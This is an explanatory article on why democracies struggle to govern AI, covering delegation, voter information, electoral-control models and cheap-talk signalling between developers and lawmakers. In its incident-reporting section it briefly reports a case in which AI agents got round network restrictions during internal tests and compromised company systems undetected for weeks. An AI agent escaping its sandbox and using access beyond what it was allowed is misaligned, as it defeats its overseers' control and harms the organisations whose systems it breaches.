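# Coordination problems in the democratic governance of AI: representatives, information and voting

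## How a democracy is meant to govern a new technology

The democratic governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort of citizens, almost always acting through the people they elect, to set the terms on which companies build and sell AI systems. Legislators pass laws, public agencies turn the laws into detailed requirements, and companies comply or face a penalty. Democracies have governed aircraft, medicines and banks in roughly this way for generations. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation, in which each party hands a task to the next and keeps some means of checking the result.

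Countries arrange the links differently. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) analysed parliamentary government as such a chain. A book with the same title traced the chain through 17 West European countries from 1945 onwards: from voters to parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. In the United States, voters choose the president and Congress separately, so an agency answers to both the president and Congress, who may disagree about its job.

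All of this depends on information getting back to those who delegate. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), delegation works because whoever delegates can monitor the work, assess it and take the task back. The power to abolish an agency is of little use to a legislature that cannot tell whether the agency is doing well.

### One rule, link by link

Suppose a country is considering a rule that would require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to report any serious safety incident to a public agency within three days. The agency could then halt the model's release.

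Some voters have to want this, or something like it, and let it affect their vote, which is already a lot to ask. The economist Nathan Goodman, writing for Econlib in 2022, points out that elections bundle issues together. A voter can't vote for a candidate's position on AI and against the same candidate's position on taxes. The winner may then have little idea which position won the election.

The winners then draft a bill. Few legislators know what a serious incident in an AI system looks like, so they ask people who do, many of whom work for AI companies. They will probably leave the exact definition to the agency, which has specialists. The agency publishes a draft, collects public comments and sets the thresholds. The legislature created the agency to know more about the subject than legislators do, but this is also a risk, because they cannot easily judge its work. *(When) Should We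 Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes the traditional remedy, administrative law, which lets courts review an agency's actions.

At the end of the chain, the company has to notice that something has happened, which can be difficult. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during the company's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

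If the three-day reporting period had started in May, the agency would have received a note about odd network traffic that nobody could interpret. If it had started in July, the report would have arrived two months after the first signs. Whoever writes the rule must specify when the period starts, but the people who know most about such signs work for the companies that the rule would bind.

Information then has to get back to voters. The company reports to the agency, the agency publishes some of what it learns, journalists and opposition politicians pick it up, and at the next election voters decide whether the legislators did a good job. Another difficulty on Goodman's list is that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If three years pass without a disaster, voters can't tell whether the rule prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway.

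### The basic concepts

A coordination problem is a situation in which people would do better by acting together but lack the information, trust or institutions to do so. For example, two groups of voters may both want independent testing of AI models but back different candidates because neither knows how large the other is. Philosophers often use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses it only for cases where the obstacle is a lack of information, as when two people want to meet but haven't agreed on a place. It calls cases where interests conflict collective action problems. In these, everyone would be better off if all did a certain thing than if nobody did, but each person sees it as in their own interest not to do it. AI companies have a collective action problem if they would all be safer at a slower pace but each stands to gain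 by going faster than the rest.

In September 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report, the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If each company would slow down once it was sure the others would too, inspectors who could verify everyone's pace would solve most of the problem. If each would rather keep racing while the others slow down, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them would rather everyone slowed down than no one did. Inspection alone does not fix that, and somebody has to make racing less attractive than slowing down. The public statements cannot settle which of these is true, since a company in either position has reason to say the same thing.

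The size of the group also matters. The encyclopedia quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand people cannot because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Voters have the same problem as the thousand, since a citizen who spends an evening reading an AI bill alone gives up that time and has almost no effect on the bill.

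A principal-agent problem arises when someone (the principal) relies on another person or organization (the agent) to act in their interests but cannot fully observe what the agent does. For example, a legislator might campaign for AI testing and then quietly let the bill die in committee. The problem usually stems from an information asymmetry, in which one side knows something relevant that the other does not. A developer, for instance, has seen how its model behaved in internal tests, while the regulator has seen only a summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe such relationships in AI as nested. Society relies on governments, governments on AI companies, and boards on executives, and at every link the people who decide may know more than the people who depend on them. An independent supervisor helps, but it is another agent and may itself depend on the company for data, access and expertise.

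The remaining terms describe how well the chain works. Salience is how much weight voters give an issue when deciding how to vote. If someone favours strict AI rules in every poll but votes based on grocery prices, the salience of AI for that voter is close to zero.

Responsiveness is how much policy, or a politician's behaviour, changes when public opinion changes. Congruence is whether policy, or a politician's position, matches what the majority wants. For example, suppose 55 percent of voters in Ohio and 80 percent in Oregon want compulsory safety tests for AI models, but only Oregon requires them. Policy is responsive, since the state with more support has the law. It is congruent in Oregon but not in Ohio, where a majority also wants the tests.

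American states show this pattern on a large scale. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated state-level opinion on 39 policies in areas such as abortion, health care and education. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, yet it matched the majority only half the time, no better than chance. Individual legislators do somewhat better. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with how their districts voted in later referendums on the same laws, and found a match 66 percent of the time. This probably understates how often legislators agree with their districts, because citizens had gathered signatures against all of these laws. Salience seems to help. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, an article on immigration and health policy in the states, reports that Lax and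 Phillips found policy both more responsive to opinion and more likely to match the majority on more salient issues. Most of these subjects are old and familiar, and policy on a new, technical one could easily match opinion less often.

### Where the chain can fail

Democratic governance of a new technology can fail because representatives do not act for the people who elected them, because voters and officials lack accurate information, or because the voting rule elects someone most voters did not want.

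Problems with representatives, information and voting make one another worse. Voters who never learn that their representative weakened an incident-reporting rule cannot punish the representative for it, and a representative who knows this has less to fear from weakening the rule. Even voters who do find out need someone else to vote for. Under plurality voting, where each voter picks one candidate and the one with the most votes wins, two similar candidates can divide a majority between them and both lose. *Approval Voting* gives the US presidential election of 1912 as an example: Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft, a former and a sitting Republican president, split a majority of the popular vote, and Woodrow Wilson won. Fear of such a split protects incumbents. In a model by the economist Myerson (1999), voters can keep supporting a corrupt party that shares their policy views because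 each expects like-minded voters to do the same and does not want to waste a vote. This protection can in turn leave voters less informed, since a legislator who is safe from defeat has less reason to fund an agency that could reveal embarrassing information.

The threat of losing an election may deserve less weight than this. Matsusaka found no reliable evidence that legislators matched their districts more often when their seats were competitive, when they could run again or when the media were paying attention. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed ideology 72 percent of the time. On this evidence, voters get representation mostly by electing people who already agree with them, so they need to know a candidate's general outlook more than they need to watch every vote. That helps voters with little time, but it is less useful for AI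 policy if a candidate's outlook gives little clue to what they would do about, say, incident reports.

### Why AI is a hard case

AI strains the chain because it changes quickly, is technically difficult, and is understood mainly by a few firms. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei runs the frontier developer Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments respond. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature elected at the start of such a period would be regulating a very different technology by the end. Expertise does not fully make up for the lost time. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding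 capabilities and uneven risk management*, which summarises an international review of the evidence, tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the world, and developers often keep control of key information. Officials risk leaving the public exposed if they wait for better evidence, and writing a bad rule if they act without it.

AI also changes the chain itself. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes government as a loop in which institutions take in demands, process them and report back, and argues that AI can overload it. One person with a language model can send an agency thousands of different, plausible comments on a draft regulation, and the agency may have a legal duty to process them all. Our imagined reporting rule would have to pass through that stage. AI can also improve the flow of information.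 *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) suggests it could give voters balanced information and help people with opposing views find common ground.

A country's choices on AI also depend on states that its voters do not control. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that countries, like companies, can slow themselves but not each other, and they cite Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can pace development. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI, a position that also suits an American AI company. The argument about China is a strong objection to a long pause in training new models, but hardly an objection to a duty to report incidents, which gives a rival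 very little. Rivals can also reach agreements. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union, still Cold War enemies, opened missile sites to inspection by the other side. The argument still makes representatives harder to judge. When a legislator votes down a popular AI rule and cites China, voters may be unable to tell whether the legislator is protecting them or making an excuse, because the relevant intelligence is often secret.

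### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from the United States, and much of it concerns subjects other than AI. Researchers use formal models to work out what follows if voters and politicians pursue given aims. These models can show whether an election or a voting rule could do its job even in principle, but not how often real people behave that way. Surveys measure what the public wants and what officials think it wants, but they are weak on detail. Matsusaka observes that a poll usually asks about the general idea of a law, while a referendum asks about the law itself, and that early polls on ballot measures predict the final vote badly. A large majority for "regulating AI" is therefore weak evidence of support for a three-day reporting deadline.

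Experiments give better evidence about causes. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign a treatment to people in their ordinary setting. For example, they can send some legislators a poll of their own district and send others nothing, then compare votes to see whether the information made a difference. Similar experiments on citizens test which messages inform them and which merely persuade them. Records of donations, lobbying and lawmaking show who paid, who met whom and which bills passed. It is harder to tell whether the money changed a vote, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. Company disclosures and government documents can show what officials knew about a model and when they knew it.

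Places that changed their voting rules show how real parties and voters react to a reform, though a city that adopts one may already have been unusual. Trials of new institutions test whether they could do the job of a part of the democratic process that works poorly. Some trials use mini-publics, panels of citizens picked by lot who study a question, discuss it and give a judgment. Others use AI delegates, systems that learn a person's political views and then monitor politics for that person, advise them or vote on their behalf.

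## Models of elections as a control on politicians

Economists who model elections as a control on politicians usually assume that people in office look after themselves. They then work out how far the next election can bring a politician's interests into line with the voters'. The answer depends on what voters can see and on whether they use elections to punish bad politicians or to pick good ones.

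### Elections as punishment

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models a country where everyone wants the same amount of public spending, so the only conflict is between the public and the person in office. The officeholder earns a salary and "political income", which comes from overpaying government contractors and getting part of the money back as campaign contributions, lecture fees or the promise of a job. More spending brings more political income, so an officeholder who faces no election spends more than the public wants.

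Voters respond by setting a ceiling on spending and removing any politician who exceeds it. Exceeding the ceiling brings the maximum political income now, while respecting it brings another term. A politician who wants another term respects the ceiling if the income given up now is smaller than the income they would lose by leaving office, discounted because it lies in the future.

Voters therefore can't push the ceiling as low as they like, because a politician who is left too little takes the maximum and leaves office. If a politician would earn the same salary outside politics and discounts the future at 5 percent a year (an illustrative figure), then by Barro's formula voters have to tolerate about 10 percent of the maximum political income for two-year terms, 18 percent for four-year terms and 26 percent for six-year terms. A higher official salary lowers these figures because the politician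 has more to lose, so in this model cutting politicians' pay, though popular, weakens voters' control over them.

The threat of being voted out also disappears in a politician's last term. Barro suggested that a pension conditional on good behaviour, or a later appointment arranged by the party, could take its place. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, noticed a worse problem. If everyone knows which term is the last, voters have no reason to elect anyone to it. The politician then has nothing to lose in the term before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn's solution was to treat the competitors as parties, which last indefinitely and can discipline their members.

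Ferejohn's voters are also less well informed than Barro's. Barro's voters see exactly what the politician spends, while Ferejohn's see only results, which depend on both the politician's effort and circumstances. This is a case of moral hazard, in which an agent can slack and blame bad luck because the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Voters can only set a standard for results and remove an incumbent who falls short. The incumbent stops trying if the standard is too high and makes little effort if it is too low.

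In Ferejohn's simplest worked case, good and bad circumstances are equally likely, and the incumbent sees them before deciding how hard to work. The best standard voters can set is one the incumbent meets half the time. The other half of the time, the incumbent sees that meeting it would take too much effort, does nothing and accepts defeat. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, corrected part of this analysis by showing that voters do better with standards that grow more lenient over time, because these lead the politician to work harder early on.

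Two of Ferejohn's other results apply to large democracies. Voters have less control when only two parties compete, because losing matters less to a party that can expect to return to office once the other stumbles. Voters can also lose control entirely if each judges the incumbent by what they personally receive. The incumbent needs only a bare majority and can leave out any group that asks for more than the others, so the groups keep lowering their demands until they ask for nothing. Voters can avoid this by all judging the incumbent on how the country as a whole is doing, but they must first agree on how to measure that, which is a coordination problem. On AI, some voters care most about jobs, others about children using chatbots and others about catastrophic accidents. A legislator may be able to satisfy just enough of them with a token measure for each group.

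### Elections as selection

In Barro's and Ferejohn's models, all politicians are alike, so a voter loses nothing by throwing out an incumbent. When politicians differ, the threat to vote out an incumbent is harder to believe. A voter may be furious with a legislator who killed an AI bill and still prefer that legislator to a challenger who would also kill the bill and, in the voter's opinion, ruin the schools. As Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) put the argument, forward-looking voters choose whichever candidate they expect to do better from now on, so simply punishing past failure is no longer their best rule.

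Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasted two uses of elections, deterring bad behaviour and choosing good politicians. Fearon defined A as accountable to B if A is obliged to act on B's behalf and B can reward or punish A for how they do so. Elections give voters this power, but they also let voters choose who holds office. Choosing well is difficult because voters cannot tell good politicians from bad ones before electing them, a problem known as adverse selection. After reviewing the evidence, Fearon concluded that voters see elections much more as a chance to choose good politicians than as a way to deter bad behaviour.

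Voters can use elections to punish bad behaviour and to select better politicians, and these two uses can support each other. Aruoba and colleagues point out that if only some politicians are tempted to slack, bad results are evidence about which kind is in office, and removing the incumbent both punishes slacking and improves selection. The two uses conflict when an incumbent has behaved badly on one matter but is still the better candidate overall. Selection has an advantage on a subject as changeable as AI, because voters can choose someone who shares their aims even though they cannot list in advance the decisions that will come up.

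### When a legislator follows the voters

A simple condition describes how the threat of electoral punishment works. Suppose that a legislator has to vote on a bill that most constituents want. Let R be the value of another term in office, and let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a benefit next term as a fraction of its value today. Let c be how much the legislator loses by voting as the constituents wish, whether through lost donations, the anger of party leaders or the discomfort of supporting a bill the legislator thinks is bad.

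If the chance of re-election is p₁ after following the voters and p₀ after defying them, following is worth δ × p₁ × R − c and defying is worth δ × p₀ × R. Writing Δp for the difference p₁ − p₀, the legislator follows the voters when

c ≤ δ × Δp × R.

Barro's rule is the special case in which Δp equals 1, because obedience guarantees another term and disobedience rules it out. Real voters are far less attentive. Suppose, for illustration, that the bill requires safety tests for AI models, that another term is worth 100 to the legislator, that δ is 0.9 and that supporting the bill brings a loss of 5.

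| Situation | Δp | δ × Δp × R | Cost c | Legislator's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low salience | 0.01 | 0.9 | 5 | Against |
| High salience | 0.10 | 9 | 5 | For |
| High salience, but opponents of the bill campaign against its supporters | 0.05 | 4.5 | 5 | Against |

The same share of voters could support the bill in every row. With low salience, hardly anyone will change their vote because of the bill, so the legislator opposes it, giving up one percentage point of re-election chances to avoid a cost of 5. The legislator switches to supporting the bill only when Δp reaches about 5.6 points. In the last row, a super PAC has halved the electoral reward for supporting the bill. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.

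A retiring legislator has an R of zero and votes against the bill however much voters care. One who already wanted the tests has a c of zero or less and votes for the bill even if no voters are paying attention. Selection acts through c, by putting legislators of the second kind in office, so it can work on subjects that most voters ignore.

### One vote for many issues

Issues like AI testing tend to have a small Δp because voters cast one vote for a candidate who will decide hundreds of questions. *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) gives three reasons why competition between candidates may fail to align policy on a particular issue with what citizens want. All three depend on many issues being bundled into one vote.

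Candidate selection within parties can lead to a policy that most voters oppose. In a model in the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, the majority group within each party picks a candidate who shares its preferences. Suppose 100 voters choose between two parties based only on taxes. The low-tax party has 45 members, 25 of whom oppose AI testing, so it nominates a candidate who also opposes it. Only five people outside the party oppose testing, so 70 of the 100 voters want it. If at least six of the unaffiliated voters prefer low taxes, the party wins, and its 25 opponents of testing have blocked it without any voter making a mistake.

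With more parties, voters can find one closer to their views. *Issue-bundling*, a survey experiment in the United States, varied the number of candidates while keeping their platforms fixed. With four parties, people's votes followed their policy preferences more closely than with two. The improvement was much larger for moral issues than for economic ones, which suggests that bundling most limits voters' ability to express opinions outside the main economic contest. However, the parties were hypothetical, and a real four-party system would also change how politicians behave.

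Besley and Coate's remedy is to let citizens put a single question on the ballot. In 23 American states, citizens can do something similar by forcing a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka studied 33 of these referendums, in which voters struck down 15 of the laws. The laws had already met opposition, but the results show that legislators can win office and still pass laws that most voters reject when they vote on them separately. Such a referendum can only block a law, so it doesn't help voters whose legislature has refused to pass one.

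### Why a few companies can outweigh many citizens

Some people affected by a law can influence it much more easily than others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. A company that stands to lose a billion dollars from a rule will pay for lobbyists even if no other company helps, while a citizen who stands to lose a few dollars won't.

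*Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) gives American sugar subsidies as an example. The subsidies cost each person $5.75 a year and brought the industry $1.5 billion. The time and trouble of finding out about sugar policy would be worth more than $5.75 to a voter, so the government could grant the subsidy, collect a campaign contribution and lose hardly any votes. The 61 senators who supported a price subsidy had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's political committee, against $1,461 for the 35 who opposed it, though the industry may only have been giving to senators who already supported it.

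Przeworski and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. If voters ignore only policies that do each of them little harm, politicians can sell only those policies. Opposition parties also have a reason to find out about such deals and publicise them for free.

The reassurance that harms are small may not apply to AI, because a serious accident could cost each citizen far more than $5.75. But a citizen's incentive to study AI policy depends on that harm multiplied by the tiny chance that one better-informed vote changes the outcome, and the product can be small even when the harm is enormous. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few, already know the subject and can see what a bill would cost them. They do not all want the same rules, though, and a company that expects to meet a standard easily may lobby for it.

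### Following voters who are mistaken

A legislator follows the voters whenever c ≤ δ × Δp × R, even when the voters are wrong. Suppose most voters oppose an incident-reporting rule for AI companies because they believe it would let officials read private conversations with chatbots. A legislator who has studied the bill knows that it would not, so c now measures how much the legislator minds voting against a good rule. With the numbers from the high-salience case, the electoral reward is 9 and c is 5, so the legislator votes against the rule. Political scientists call it pandering when a politician does what voters want while knowing that it is bad for them.

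A politician has less reason to pander if voters will soon see the results. Przeworski and colleagues describe an incumbent who adopts an unpopular policy because it is so much better that voters will support it once they have experienced it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that voters learn before the election that nobody has read their chats, and that they then reward the legislator by as much as they would otherwise have punished. The expected Δp falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the reward for pandering from 9 to 3.6, so the legislator supports the rule. If the chance is only 10 percent, the reward is still 7.2 and the legislator panders. This effect does little to protect rules meant to prevent rare disasters, because voters may never see their benefits.

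*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares three ways of making public decisions: by referendum, by a politician who can stand for re-election, and by a "judge" whom voters cannot remove. Officials in the model want to stay in office but also to leave a good legacy. A judge has no reason to pander, but voters cannot replace one whose idea of a good legacy differs from theirs. This trade-off provides the main theoretical arguments for and against giving technical decisions on AI to an independent agency, which can ignore justified complaints as easily as public panic.

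Informing voters better does not fully solve the problem either. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* describes models in which politicians change their behaviour when voters learn more. Sometimes the new policies are worse for voters, and sometimes voters learn less from politicians' behaviour about whom to re-elect. For example, if voters begin to follow how their representatives vote on AI but not what the bills contain, it becomes riskier for representatives to defy them, even though the voters are no more likely to be right.

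### Delegates and trustees

Whether a legislator who overrules the public has failed depends on what representatives are supposed to do. On the delegate view, they should do what their constituents want. On the trustee view, they should use their own judgment to serve their constituents' interests, even when the constituents disagree. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of the trustee view, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

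If 70 percent of a district wants compulsory AI testing and its representative votes no, the representative has failed under the delegate view, whatever the reason, while under the trustee view the judgment depends on the reason. A representative who voted no because of a donation has failed under both views, but one who honestly believed the tests would miss the real dangers may have done what a trustee should.

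Circumstances can also change after an election. Przeworski and colleagues describe a new government that discovers its predecessor hid how little money was left. The policy it promised may no longer be good for voters, who would agree to drop it if they could see the accounts. But they can't, and a government that has just broken a promise has an obvious motive to make this excuse. Voters will therefore sometimes punish a change that was in their interest or forgive one that wasn't. They are in the same position when legislators cite secret intelligence about AI.

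Matsusaka offers a standard between the two views: a legislator represents citizens by voting as they would if they were informed about the law. This allows a trustee to depart from public opinion because he knows more than the public, but not because he has different values. The standard is hard to apply to AI, since even experts disagree about what the same test results mean. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a trustee should be able to name the fact that would change voters' minds and, where secrecy allows, publish it.

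### Testing the models

The models leave out a great deal. Barro assumes that voters all want the same thing and see all spending, and Ferejohn assumes that candidates have identical abilities and never collude. The compliance condition treats a vote on a bill as a single calculation, although a legislator may not know what the district wants. No one can observe what a seat is worth to its holder, so when a legislator defies the district, a researcher can always suppose that the seat was worth less than it seemed. The useful tests therefore compare situations in which one part of the condition changes.

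If the threat of defeat controls politicians, they should follow voters less closely in their final term, when R is zero, and more closely in competitive seats or under media scrutiny, when Δp is larger. Matsusaka found none of these patterns reliably. Other studies that Matsusaka reviews typically find that legislators do not change the ideological direction of their votes in their last term, and that voters punish legislators for going against them, but too lightly to create a strong incentive. However, most studies of changes in a district's opinion find that its legislator moves at least somewhat in response.

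These results favour selection, but some of the apparent effect of ideology could be an effect of elections. Matsusaka measures ideology from legislators' past votes, and acknowledges that those votes may reflect what constituents wanted or what the legislator needed to do to win re-election.

Voters do punish politicians for some things, despite the weak results for legislators' individual votes. Ferejohn notes that in virtually every country researchers had studied, the state of the economy strongly affected whether the government survived. People notice when they lose a job or prices rise, and they know whom to blame, whereas few could name a bill that their state legislator opposed. The compliance condition fits both findings, since Δp is large for a recession and tiny for most bills. It is probably tiny for most AI legislation too, until something goes wrong that voters can see for themselves.

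## Models of how voters and lawmakers become informed or misled

Voters who cannot name a bill their legislator opposed may be making sensible use of their time. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that a rational person gathers information only while its benefit outweighs the time and other resources it takes. For a voter, the benefit is a better election result, and one vote almost never changes the result.

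Suppose that the better of two candidates would be worth $5,000 to a voter, that reading about their AI policies would raise the voter's chance of picking the better one from 50 to 90 percent, and that one ballot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of the reading is

0.4 × $5,000 × 1/100,000 = $0.02.

An expected benefit of two cents is too small to justify a voter spending an evening reading an AI bill. Even if the stakes were a hundred times higher, the reading would be worth only $2. Economists call the choice not to read the bill rational ignorance.

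Downs recognized that some people have reason to become informed, because they enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or need the information to sway other voters or lobby the government. Everyone also picks up a little information from friends, newspapers and the radio without seeking it out. Other voters save effort by comparing the parties' ideologies instead of their policies.

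The two-cent figure also assumes a selfish voter. Suppose instead that the voter values a dollar for a stranger at one cent, and that the better candidate would bring the same $5,000 to each of 200,000 people in the district. Electing that candidate is then worth another $10 million to the voter, and the reading is worth another $40. This may be why some people do study AI policy. But most of the benefit still goes to others, so voters remain in the position of Hume's thousand people with a meadow to drain, as Downs argued in a 1957 book that Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes.

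Persuaders can influence uninformed voters without lying. Downs pointed out that they supply only the facts that favour their own side, so people with the money to spread facts have more influence than their own votes give them. For example, an AI developer could truthfully advertise every test its model passed and leave out the one it failed.

### When many uninformed voters choose well

A group of poorly informed voters can still make a good decision. The Condorcet jury theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. An odd number of voters each pick the correct option with probability p, independently of one another, and the majority decides. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

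With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At 60 percent accuracy, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. With 101 voters, the probability is the sum of the probabilities of every result from 51 to 101 correct votes.

| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 97.9% |
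| 45% | 42.5% | about 16% |

If voters' mistakes were independent, rational ignorance would do little damage in a large electorate, because the mistakes would mostly cancel out. For example, if 10,001 people were each right 51 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

A shared source of information breaks this independence. Suppose that 21 of the 101 voters take their opinion of an AI bill from the same website, which is right 60 percent of the time, and that the other 80 decide independently with the same accuracy. When the website is right, the majority is almost certain to be right, since only 30 of the other 80 need to agree. When the website is wrong, 51 of the 80 must be right, which happens about 29 percent of the time. The majority's overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.29, or about 71 percent, down from 98 percent, even though each voter is as accurate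 as before. If 51 or more voters follow the website, the majority is right exactly as often as the website is.

A source that misleads people about a particular bill does even more harm. If a false rumour that an incident-reporting rule exposes private chats lowers each voter's accuracy to 45 percent, a larger electorate is more likely than a smaller one to reject a good rule. Experiments would have to measure how much such a rumour actually sways people.

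Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, argues that American voters' errors have become less likely to cancel out. Party labels and endorsements used to help people with little information find the candidate who would serve them best. As the parties' supporters have come to dislike each other, people increasingly use the same labels to tell which side to be on. As a remedy, Ross proposes regulating and structuring large language models so that voters can easily find out how a policy would affect them.

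This would reduce the time and effort that Downs said voters need to become informed, but it could also lead millions of them to make the same mistake. If everyone followed the same model and it was right 90 percent of the time, the electorate would also be right 90 percent of the time. That is far more accurate than most individuals, but less accurate than a majority vote among 101 people who judge independently and are each right 60 percent of the time. Voters would do best with several good models that make different mistakes, or with one that they consult and sometimes overrule.

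### Talk that nobody can check

A lawmaker has more reason than a voter to learn about AI, because one vote in a legislature counts for much more. But the people who can explain the risks often have a stake in what lawmakers conclude. Economists use the term cheap talk for costless, unverifiable messages from an informed party to a decision-maker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a decision-maker can learn from such messages when the two sides want somewhat different things.

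Suppose a developer knows how risky its new model is. Call the risk θ, which to the lawmaker is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The lawmaker chooses how strict the regulation will be, a number a, and wants it to match the risk. The developer wants it to be weaker by b = 0.1. Both dislike large errors much more than small ones, so their losses are quadratic:

- Lawmaker's loss: (a − θ)²
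- Developer's loss: (a − (θ − b))²

If the lawmaker believed every number the developer reported, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the regulation it wanted. A lawmaker who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, but the developer would then subtract 0.2, so no system of exact reports is credible.

A vaguer message can be credible. The developer could say only that the risk θ is "low", meaning below some cutoff c, or "high", meaning above it. A lawmaker who hears "low" knows only that θ lies between 0 and c, so the best choice is the midpoint, c/2. After "high", the best choice is the midpoint of the upper range, (c + 1)/2.

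A developer whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "low", developers with slightly higher risks would also prefer "low" and would lie. With quadratic losses, it is indifferent when the regulation it wants, c − b, lies halfway between the two policies:

c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

c = 1/2 + 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.7. The lawmaker sets strictness at 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A developer whose risk is 0.7 wants strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from either policy. Developers with lower risks prefer 0.35 and those with higher risks prefer 0.85, so no developer gains by lying.

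The same reasoning rules out a third message. Take any cut y, and let x and z be the next boundaries below and above it. A developer at y is indifferent when

y − b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2],

which rearranges to

z − y = (y − x) − 4b.

Each interval must therefore be shorter than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.4. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, derives the equivalent formula for a sender who wants a higher action than the decision-maker does, where each interval is longer than the one below. With three messages, the top interval would need some width, so the middle one would have to be longer than 0.4 and the bottom one longer than 0.8. Together they would take up more than 1.2, but the whole range is only 1. A third message is possible only if b is below 1/12.

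For even two messages to be credible, the interval below the top one must be wider than 4b. Once b reaches 0.25, that interval would fill the whole range, leaving no risks for "high" to describe. The lawmaker then can't believe anything the developer says, and sets strictness at 0.5 regardless. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, always divide the range into intervals like these.

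Both sides are worse off because information is lost. The lawmaker's average loss is 0.083 after learning nothing and 0.031 with the two messages. The developer's average loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041, and would be only 0.010 if the lawmaker always knew the true risk. The developer would therefore want, before it knows how risky its model will be, a way to make its later reports believable.

The uneven intervals also make warnings more informative than reassurance. "High" tells the lawmaker that the risk is between 0.7 and 1, while "low" leaves everything from 0 to 0.7. This holds only if the developer wants weaker rules than the lawmaker does. A developer that wants stricter rules, perhaps because its rivals would struggle to meet them, would put the cut at 0.3, so its "high" would cover everything from 0.3 to 1 and be less informative than its "low". A lawmaker therefore has to know whether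 a company wants weaker or stricter rules before deciding how much weight to give an alarming statement by its chief executive.

Talk can be more informative when it covers more than one subject. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and wants the customer to buy either one. The seller can credibly say which is better because it doesn't care which one the customer picks, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer that wants few rules of any kind may still be honest about whether its model poses a greater risk in hacking or in biology, as long as rules on either would burden it about equally.

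Consulting a second expert can also help. If both experts know θ, the lawmaker can respond to conflicting reports with a policy that both dislike, so neither gains by lying when the other tells the truth. Wolitzky says it is not necessarily realistic to assume that such a policy exists. For AI, it may be even harder to find a second expert who knows as much about an unreleased model as its developer but doesn't share the developer's interests.

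### Evidence that can be checked

If the developer can prove what it knows, the lawmaker can in principle learn all of it, even if no law requires disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. Sellers may say as little as they like but may not lie. If a seller promises "at least six apples" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they assume that the box is empty.

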